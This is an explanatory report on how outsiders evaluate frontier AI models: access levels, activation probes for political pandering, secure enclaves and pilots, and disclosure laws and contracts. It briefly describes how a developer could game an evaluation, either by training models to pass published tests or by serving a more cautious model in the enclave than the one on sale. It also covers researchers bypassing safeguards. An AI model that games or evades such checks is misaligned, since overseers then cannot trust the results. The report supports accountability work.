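In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its website. The database should have contained only data from public models, but it also held some output from restricted models. An outside security researcher found and reported the fault. METR investigated and found no sign that the attackers had discovered the fault or read any private data.

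These incidents show that stolen credentials and accidental exposure are practical problems for evaluators. They also show why it helps to separate different kinds of access, since the researcher whose server was attacked had no sensitive credentials to lose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the people testing the model see its output. Staff also practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR lacks access to one model can help a listener guess which model it can access.

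### Who should prevent it

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards against weaponisation and every risk on their list except model manipulation. To guard against theft, they suggest reviewing evaluators' sessions, requiring evaluators to destroy data afterwards and using systems that don't allow files to leave. The developer can guard against reconstruction by limiting the API to what the agreed test requires. Access that outlasts an evaluation has the simplest remedy, a credential that expires automatically.

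They make the developer responsible for all the technical safeguards, and both sides for nearly everything else. METR's experience suggests that evaluators must provide some technical safeguards too, since only METR could have kept the stolen key off a researcher's personal server. Small evaluators may struggle to afford this work. METR has hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time engineer, but an academic group that tests one model a year could hardly do the same. Strict security requirements could therefore leave developers with only a few evaluators to choose from, all of whom depend on the same companies for access.

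### One test, three ways to run it

Casper and colleagues give an example of a test that needs a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Questioning can turn up examples of pandering, but it can't show that there are none. So the evaluator collects conversations in which users reveal that they are conservative or liberal, and records the activations at one layer of the network as a list of numbers $h$. A simple classifier, called a probe, then estimates the probability that the user is conservative:

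$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The evaluator fits $w$ and $b$ on 10,000 conversations and tests the probe on 1,000 others. If the probe's accuracy is within three percentage points of 50%, the evaluator has found no trace of the user's politics at that layer. If other probes and other layers give the same result, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them.

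A capable model probably encodes what its users have just told it, so a probe for that information would likely be right nearly every time. That accuracy wouldn't show that the model tailors its answers to please users. To test that, the evaluator would have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change, which requires even deeper access.

The developer could send the evaluator the weights. The evaluator could then try any probe on any layer and repeat the test years later. The developer's staff would have little to do after the transfer, but the evaluator would need expensive, very secure machines. A single theft would expose the whole model, and no contract could undo that.

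An on-site visit lets evaluators adapt their tests as they work while the model's weights stay in the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors, about 300 in all, examine nuclear facilities in person. The developer has to screen the visitors, supervise them and give them working equipment, and any follow-up requires another visit. Visitors will also learn something about how the company works, but Casper and colleagues consider this a smaller risk than the one posed by the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

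The third option is an API that returns only chosen internal values. The developer's engineers have to spend time building it, but the developer can reuse it for later models and other evaluators. If the API returns 10,000 activations for each of the 11,000 conversations, the evaluator receives 110 million numbers. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal values would let a skilled recipient reconstruct parts of the weights. A safer version would fit the probe on the developer's servers and return only its accuracy. Casper and colleagues suggest that the evaluator could first write and debug the code on a mock model.

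| | Weights | On-site visit | API that returns only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely loss | The whole model | Know-how and some internal details | Very little |
| Developer's staff time | Low | High for every visit | High at first, then low |
| Evaluator's freedom to change the test | Complete | High | Low |
| Who can repeat the test | The evaluator at any time | The evaluator, on another visit | Any evaluator, while the developer keeps the model running |

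Public verification is similarly limited in all three cases. If the evaluator published the conversations and the code, readers could judge whether the test was sensible, but they couldn't run it on the model. Publication would also let the developer train the next model to pass the test.

For a fixed test like this one, the API is the best choice if the developer expects to use it more than a few times. An on-site visit makes more sense when the evaluators don't yet know what they are looking for, as after the Hugging Face incident. With the API, the evaluator sees only a single number and has to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model. Visitors can at least watch the code run, and an enclave could provide a signed record.

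## Testing a secret model on secret questions, 2024 to 2026

With controlled access, the developer keeps its weights, but its servers receive the evaluator's questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) found that earlier proposals for protecting both sides' privacy also mostly protected the developer. Under one proposal, auditors could run many kinds of code on a private model, but the developer had to read and approve all of it. When the owners of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3, they compromised by using a "semi-private" set that they were willing to expose to commercial APIs and holding back their fully private one.

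Researchers have proposed four remedies: a neutral third party, computation on encrypted data, mathematical proofs about a hidden model, and enclaves. They differ in whom each side must trust and how much they slow the test.

### A neutral party or encrypted arithmetic

A third party that both sides trust can receive the model and the questions, run the test on its own machines and report the score. This doesn't slow the model down, but the third party can see both the model and the questions, so one dishonest employee or break-in could expose them. A third party that served several developers would also hold all of their weights at once. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulties too, because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

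Encrypted computation lets the developer and the evaluator run the test without a third party. In the simplest version, the developer splits each weight $w$ into a random number $r$ and the remainder $w - r$, keeps one part and sends the other to the evaluator. The evaluator converts its questions to numbers and splits them in the same way. Each part looks random, so neither side learns anything from the parts it receives. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own parts. To multiply them, the two sides have to exchange more scrambled values, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every token. At the end, the two sides combine their parts to get the score.

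*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of these two methods with that of an enclave. To represent the third party, the team used an ordinary cloud machine with an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The enclave was the same kind of machine in its protected mode. For encrypted computation, the team ran a system called EzPC on two such machines joined by a fast network.

| Model | Third party, seconds per item | Enclave, seconds per item | Encrypted, seconds per item | Data exchanged per item when encrypted |
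|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.32 | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (language) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.2 | 15 GB |
| Llama2-7B (language) | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 39 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.33 | 0.3 GB |

The enclave slowed Llama2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, by about 1%. It slowed the much smaller BERT-Base by 18%, probably because fixed overhead matters more when a job takes about a millisecond. On Llama2-7B, encrypted computation took 230 times as long as the third party took. The full test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes in the enclave and more than 17 hours with encryption. Much of the delay probably came from the network, since 39 GB takes about 13 seconds to cross the link in one direction.

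Rajore and colleagues call the encrypted method tractable, which is fair for short questions, but on the 2024 figures it is too slow for large models that reason at length. They averaged ten samples of 100 tokens each. A model that reasons before it answers may write 10,000 tokens, and each token needs another pass through the network. Even at one second per pass, one question would take nearly three hours. EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many developers treat as a trade secret, and its efficient version assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly.

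### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof to support claims about a model's score. The developer publishes a hash of the weights $H(W)$, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes. For each test item $x$, the developer runs the model and generates a proof that weights with this fingerprint produce the reported answer from $x$. Anyone can then check the proofs and calculate the score.

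This stops a developer from inventing a result, whereas API access does not. But it doesn't let the evaluator keep the questions secret from the developer, who has to see them to produce the proofs. South and colleagues describe how to hide a benchmark from the public, but not from the company that runs the model.

The proofs also take a lot of computation to make. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single step of text generation took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219 GB key file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The work of making a proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations the model performs. If operations grew in proportion to parameters, a model with eight billion parameters would need almost three years per token on the same equipment, though the real ratio depends on the architecture. South and colleagues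 noted in 2024 that proof systems were getting faster, but they still ruled out their own system for the most advanced models.

### How an enclave works

Enclaves run at close to normal speed because the chip computes on unencrypted data and encrypts it only when it leaves the chip. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. Trask and colleagues explain how that trust extends from the chip to a whole evaluation.

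The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certificates, a signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

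As the enclave starts up, it measures each layer of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. One common way to do this is to combine each layer $L_i$ with the previous measurement and hash the result:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, L_i).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing any layer changes every later measurement, so the final value depends on the whole stack.

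The chip then signs a report of the measurements, called an attestation. The report includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which ties the encrypted connection to the measured software, not just to some machine that can produce a valid report.

A measurement is useful only if people know which software produces it. The developers therefore publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file and the same measurement. If even one honest person gets a different value, that exposes a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, but those layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version to target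 one of them.

Each owner compares the report with the expected measurements and sends its files only if everything matches. It encrypts the files so that only this enclave can read them. The approved software must also leave out ordinary features such as remote login, because an administrator who could log in could change the program after the chip signed the report.

Some kinds of enclave are slower than the one in the TRUCE experiment. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU.

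| Machine | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine at the enclave's hourly price, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The model ran only 10% slower in the enclave than on an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much to run because the enclave required renting a machine twice the size. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine. Most of the extra cost over the GPU comes from running the model without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with a GPU that supports enclaves, which looks pessimistic compared with Rajore's measurements.

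### Why both sides have to approve the code

An enclave runs whatever program its users load. If that program sends the questions to the developer, the attestation will still be accurate, since it records which program ran. Users therefore need to inspect the program before they enter any data. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, announces who is richer and deletes everything. Each enters a balance only after checking that the enclave is running this program.

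AI evaluations are harder because the model and the test program may both contain trade secrets. Each side wants to check the other's program while hiding parts of its own.

The proposed answer relies on secret code being made up of elementary operations that are not secret. A developer can black out part of its program, and software called syft-restrict checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list. Adding two arrays of numbers might be on the list, while opening a network connection would not. The evaluator can't tell what the hidden part calculates, but knows that it can't send the questions anywhere. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

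The list restricts where hidden code can send data but not what it puts in the agreed result. If the developer receives only a score from 0 to 1,000, the score can carry about ten bits of information, far too little to hide a benchmark in. A long table of results could carry much more, so the two sides also need to agree on what the results may contain. The list doesn't guarantee an honest test either, because hidden inference code could make the model more cautious than the version on sale using only permitted operations.

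PySyft, OpenMined's software for managing these approvals, follows a 2020 framework called structured transparency. The framework separates several requirements: hiding the inputs, limiting what the outputs reveal, checking that inputs and outputs are genuine, and settling who can change the rules. An enclave with approved code is good at hiding inputs and showing that a program ran as agreed. Establishing that the inputs are genuine is harder, because a developer can load any model it likes.

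Secrecy also prevents the developer from monitoring the evaluator as it could through an API, so it can't tell whether the evaluator has strayed from the agreed test and started collecting dangerous instructions. The developer could insist on code that limits the number of prompts, but it would still have to trust the evaluator about their content, especially if the developer supplied a model without safety training.

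### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined tried the process in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

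A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data, which had the same format as the real ones but invented content. The code came with policies on what it could read, how it could run and who would get the results. Both organisations then reviewed and signed it. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result.

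Those 28 minutes are probably close to a minimum, since neither side had secrets to protect and the test was tiny. Participants found the technical details of the security checks hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The pilot also let the researcher see the model's full architecture, one of the developer's main secrets.

### The 2026 pilots

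The first tests with real secrets on both sides used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. Isaac and colleagues announced them on 27 August 2026. According to OpenMined, AVERI ran the first test and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second. The institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in the Singaporean context.

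AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. MLCommons says it contains more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and has published 1,200 of them as a demonstration. For the pilot, MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Trask and colleagues describe the machine only for AVERI's test, which ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100.

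They set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark. They can skip this when a standard interface will do.
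5. Each side uploads its private files and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side receives the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both sides, as agreed.

The weights and prompts are already in the enclave when the two sides review the code, so both depend on PySyft to block any code from running until they have approved it. Checking PySyft is therefore as important as checking the evaluation code.

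The pilot did not fully carry out this design. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI could neither inspect all of the code nor rely on the list of permitted operations to cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this in advance, and AVERI accepted it. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact build because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

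The paper's figure of less than 5% extra computation comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from a measurement in the pilot. Rajore's results suggest that the figure is plausible for a language model on one H100. They provide little evidence about a model spread over many chips, which have to encrypt what they send to each other.

Model size is a serious obstacle. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected chips as their next goal, but the 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster might reveal something about the model. Agents that use the web are also difficult to test, because they need the outside connections that an enclave's software is supposed to restrict.

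Computing was a minor cost compared with the legal agreements and code review, though Trask and colleagues don't say how many hours those took. Their paper has 30 authors at five organisations, which gives a rough indication of the effort involved. Half of the authors list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined says a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has supported the work since the early prototypes, and it names Google among its early funders.

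The paper is evidence that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave and could complete a test. It includes no scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safely Gemini behaved, and it doesn't include a reason for leaving them out. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results from any part of the benchmark, which may or may not be why the scores are missing.

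### When the developer also owns the cloud

An enclave's privacy depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding. If a neutral company runs the cloud, a developer that wants to steal the questions has to recruit both. In the 2026 pilots, Google was both the developer and the cloud operator, so one of the two parties AVERI had to trust already had a reason to want the questions.

AVERI had to place more trust in Google than the basic account of enclaves suggests. If everything else in the pilot had worked as designed, Google would have needed a chip maker's help to cheat. Intel and Nvidia sell to all the large cloud companies and would risk a great deal of business by helping one of them. But Google signed and verified the attestation report, supplied an operating system that nobody else could rebuild exactly, and ran code that the evaluator couldn't fully inspect, so it might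 not have needed their help.

The arrangement was still better than an API, where prompts can end up in training data through one forgotten log. To get AVERI's prompts out of the enclave, Google's staff would have had to deliberately build a way around its protections. The pilot therefore protected well against accidents but less well against a developer determined to cheat, though there is no sign that Google tried to.

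An evaluator could ask for the enclave to run in another company's cloud, as in 2024, when neither participant owned the machines. The developer would then have to store its encrypted weights with a possible competitor and hope that company doesn't collude with the chip maker. The evaluator could also check the chip maker's signature itself instead of relying on the developer's verification service. Researchers have published attacks on enclaves, and some require physical access to the machine, which a cloud operator always has.

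Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because every platform receives the model's weights and the test questions. Suppose each of three platforms independently has a 2% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker could forge all three reports is less than one in 100,000, but the chance of a leak from at least one platform is about 6%. For a test with dangerous content, or a very valuable model, one well-chosen platform may be better.

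### What attestation proves

If the hardware is sound, an attestation proves that particular software ran on a genuine chip. If the software also hashes the files it receives, the attestation can show which model and questions it used. Schnabl and colleagues' design puts the score and the hashes of the model, evaluation code and dataset in one signed statement, which is published in a public log. Outsiders can then confirm that the score came from those files without seeing them. This also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up the results of two models.

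The proof covers only what happens inside the enclave. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes AILuminate's usual method, in which specialised models mark each response as violating the rules or not. This marking could be done in an enclave. In the 2026 pilot, however, AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves, and the proof cannot cover their judgement.

Attestation also can't show that the questions are any good. An enclave would have marked correct answers to FrontierMath's faulty problems wrong and signed the result. Rajore and colleagues propose a separate audit for this. The benchmark's owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every question and answer, which works like a locked box whose contents the owner can't change later. An auditor picks 100 boxes at random, and the owner unlocks them. If 5% of all the items were faulty, the chance that the auditor would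 find no fault is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

During the evaluation, the enclave can check that the questions match the same commitments, so the owner can't show the auditor a good benchmark and then use a bad one. The drawback is that the auditor sees 100 secret questions. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a fault on sight, which FrontierMath's earlier reviewers mostly failed to do. Even if every answer is right, a benchmark may still measure the wrong ability.

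A signed score also doesn't prove that the tested model is the one on sale. The hash of the tested weights helps only if someone can compare it with the model customers use. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by running the commercial service in an enclave too. The enclave checks that the weights match the hash in the public log before it accepts a prompt, and each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. A company would have to serve all its customers from enclaves, which is a far larger job than running a single evaluation.

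South and colleagues suggest spot checks instead. A customer who doubts a reply can challenge the company to prove that the model with the published hash produced it. If a company secretly used another model for 5% of its replies, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it. A zero-knowledge proof for each challenge would take far too long with a large model, but an enclave could rerun the prompt and sign the answer, as long as the check allowed for randomness in the model's replies. Trask and colleagues describe no check of either kind that linked the Gemini model in the enclave to the one Google's customers use.

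Even matching weights wouldn't fully settle the question, because a system prompt, a safety filter or a different setting can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The attestation has to cover those as well. Compression does change the weights, but Schnabl and colleagues' design can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest accepting an audit of the compressed model as an approximation. In their experiment, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one on a GPU scored 58.9%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in, so compression may not explain the whole gap, but a gap of that size could change a verdict.

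A hash can't show that two models are nearly the same, either. If the developer retrains a model slightly to fix a minor fault, the new version has a completely different hash, so the old score no longer formally applies and the developer needs a new test. An enclave has a clear advantage over an API here, because the developer hasn't seen the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them. If the code hasn't changed, the two sides can also skip most of the review that made the first test slow.

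## Laws, standards and contracts on access and disclosure, 2023 to 2026

Contracts and laws determine whether a company has to take part in an evaluation, who pays for it, what the evaluator must keep secret and what the public can read. An enclave can hide a test from the company whose model it holds, but it can't make the company take part. Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so the developer usually writes the terms.

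### What customers may test

Anyone with an account can test a released model within the limits of its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven companies' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that they banned much of what safety researchers do. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited bypassing a model's safeguards, even if the researcher only wanted to report the weakness. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. The team found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

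Enforcement was often lax, but the team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four companies. In the one case the team describes, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

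It is hard to know how much research such terms prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations among people who had done this work anyway. Their sample omits researchers who gave up, so it could understate the problem, but some of the people it includes had a grievance and could have overstated it.

Developers struggle to protect researchers without also protecting attackers, because both may send the same prompt, and every attacker would claim a good purpose if that were enough to excuse it. Several companies had already promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security faults, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

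Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Researchers would have to leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Disputes would be decided on the researcher's conduct rather than the company's opinion. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

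To keep the technical promise, a company needs some way to recognise researchers. Universities or non-profits could vet people, give them access keys and answer for any misuse. The company would then know from the start that an alarming prompt came from a vetted tester. But if the company chooses these institutions, it can leave out its critics. The other option is an independent appeal after a suspension, which is open to more people but leaves them without an account while they wait.

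Neither promise covers criminal law. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't authorise someone to generate images that are illegal to possess. At a 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that laws protecting security research need to be extended to tests for discrimination and harmful outputs, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

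### What invited evaluators may publish

An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually has to accept confidentiality terms first. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules of engagement among the ways a developer can protect itself. The developer may also want to read the report before publication, and what it can do after reading it matters a great deal.

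A right to correct factual errors does little harm and may improve the report. A right to remove confidential material can let a company take out evidence that readers need, as happened when Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A right to veto the whole report is worse, because readers may never learn that the test took place. If a company commissioned ten evaluations and blocked the three that went badly, the public would see only the seven good results, even though every published report was accurate.

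Outsiders can seldom tell which of these rights a developer has. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa and of joint tests between countries, relied on outward signs to judge evaluators' independence because the contracts were secret. FrontierMath's contributors could not see the terms of OpenAI's contract either. Evaluators could fix much of this by publishing the contract clause on publication rights, which reveals nothing about the model.

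Companies' public promises about outside testing also leave them much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI a score of 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests only if the company decides that a release needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

### The European Commission's right to test

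The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers to give access to their models. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, if it suspects that the company is breaking the Act but has too little information to tell, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt the second kind of investigation. The Office may first discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with it. If the Commission then requests access, "including source code", the company must provide it or face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

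*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, the machines that run it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be. No outside evaluator is known to have had this much access to a closed model.

To protect the test, the regulation also lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation requires. The Commission would have trouble proving that every log was off, but a company that disobeyed would risk a fine, rather than just the loss of a customer it might risk by breaking a similar commercial promise.

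The Commission may appoint outside experts to run evaluations, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, and the most experienced evaluators tend to have them. METR, for instance, has received free credits from developers and works under confidentiality terms with several. Developers can object to the choice of an expert but can't block it.

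Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission can therefore see far more than an ordinary evaluator but may have to disclose less to the public.

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the practical regulation took effect on 10 August. Four months is little time for a case to end in a fine, since a company gets at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings. The rules also don't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so the lack of an announcement reveals little about whether it has tested a company's models.

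### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission test a model but doesn't require it to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers routine testing by others. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's obligations in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

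According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess these models, unless a company has shown that its model is about as safe as an earlier one or can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The second exception could benefit companies that offer evaluators bad terms. If a company offers only a week of access and demands a veto over the report, good evaluators may refuse, and the company could then say that it had searched and found no evaluator. The AI Office would have to ask whether the company had searched and what terms it had offered.

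The access must be "appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. These standards can differ widely, and if best practice means what companies already do, an industry that grants little access sets itself a low standard. The code's 20-day standard limits this problem for time, but the code has no comparable figure for depth of access. It gives examples of deep access, including access to the model's internal values and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

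For models already on the market, the code offers something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access and not to train on their prompts without permission. They also promise not to sue or block evaluators for publishing their findings, if the evaluators respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless publishing them would significantly increase the danger. The main difference from the proposal is that the company still picks the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria.

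Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish a summary if the risk warrants one, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, confirms that Article 78 covers whatever the Office receives.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

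The two best-known American state laws require companies to publish information but don't give outsiders access to a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of how far outside evaluators took part. A company could comply by reporting that none did. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

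A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers at least know that something is missing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that meets the threshold.

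New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York, while California generally allows 15 days. The New York act also creates a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator.

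### Voluntary federal testing and the bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to let anyone test their models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month beforehand, but Newsday reported that companies are free to decline. The White House also decided to keep its evaluation framework private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework.

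Governments have good reasons to hide the questions in a national security test, but those reasons don't apply to the rules of the process, such as who does the testing, how much access testers get and what happens when a model does badly. NIST has shown with face recognition that a government can publish its procedure and criteria while keeping the test images secret.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls work and reports to the committee. No layer includes a public report. The accord creates no legal duty,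 though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The first deadline is easy to meet because a company only has to sign a contract, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Promising a date for the first audit and a minimum level of access would be harder and more useful.

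Each company also chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it, which gives an auditor that wants to keep the work a reason to be lenient. Having the auditor report to an independent board committee helps more if the committee, rather than the managers under examination, can hire and fire the auditor.

Three proposals in Congress, MONITOR, FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even the companies' own staff use them, though most of the act's provisions would take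 effect only after 18 months.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone |
| June executive order | In force, but companies may decline | Federal government |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor hired by each company |
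| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill, not law | Independent verification organisations |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER originally aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

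### Standards that evaluators can point to

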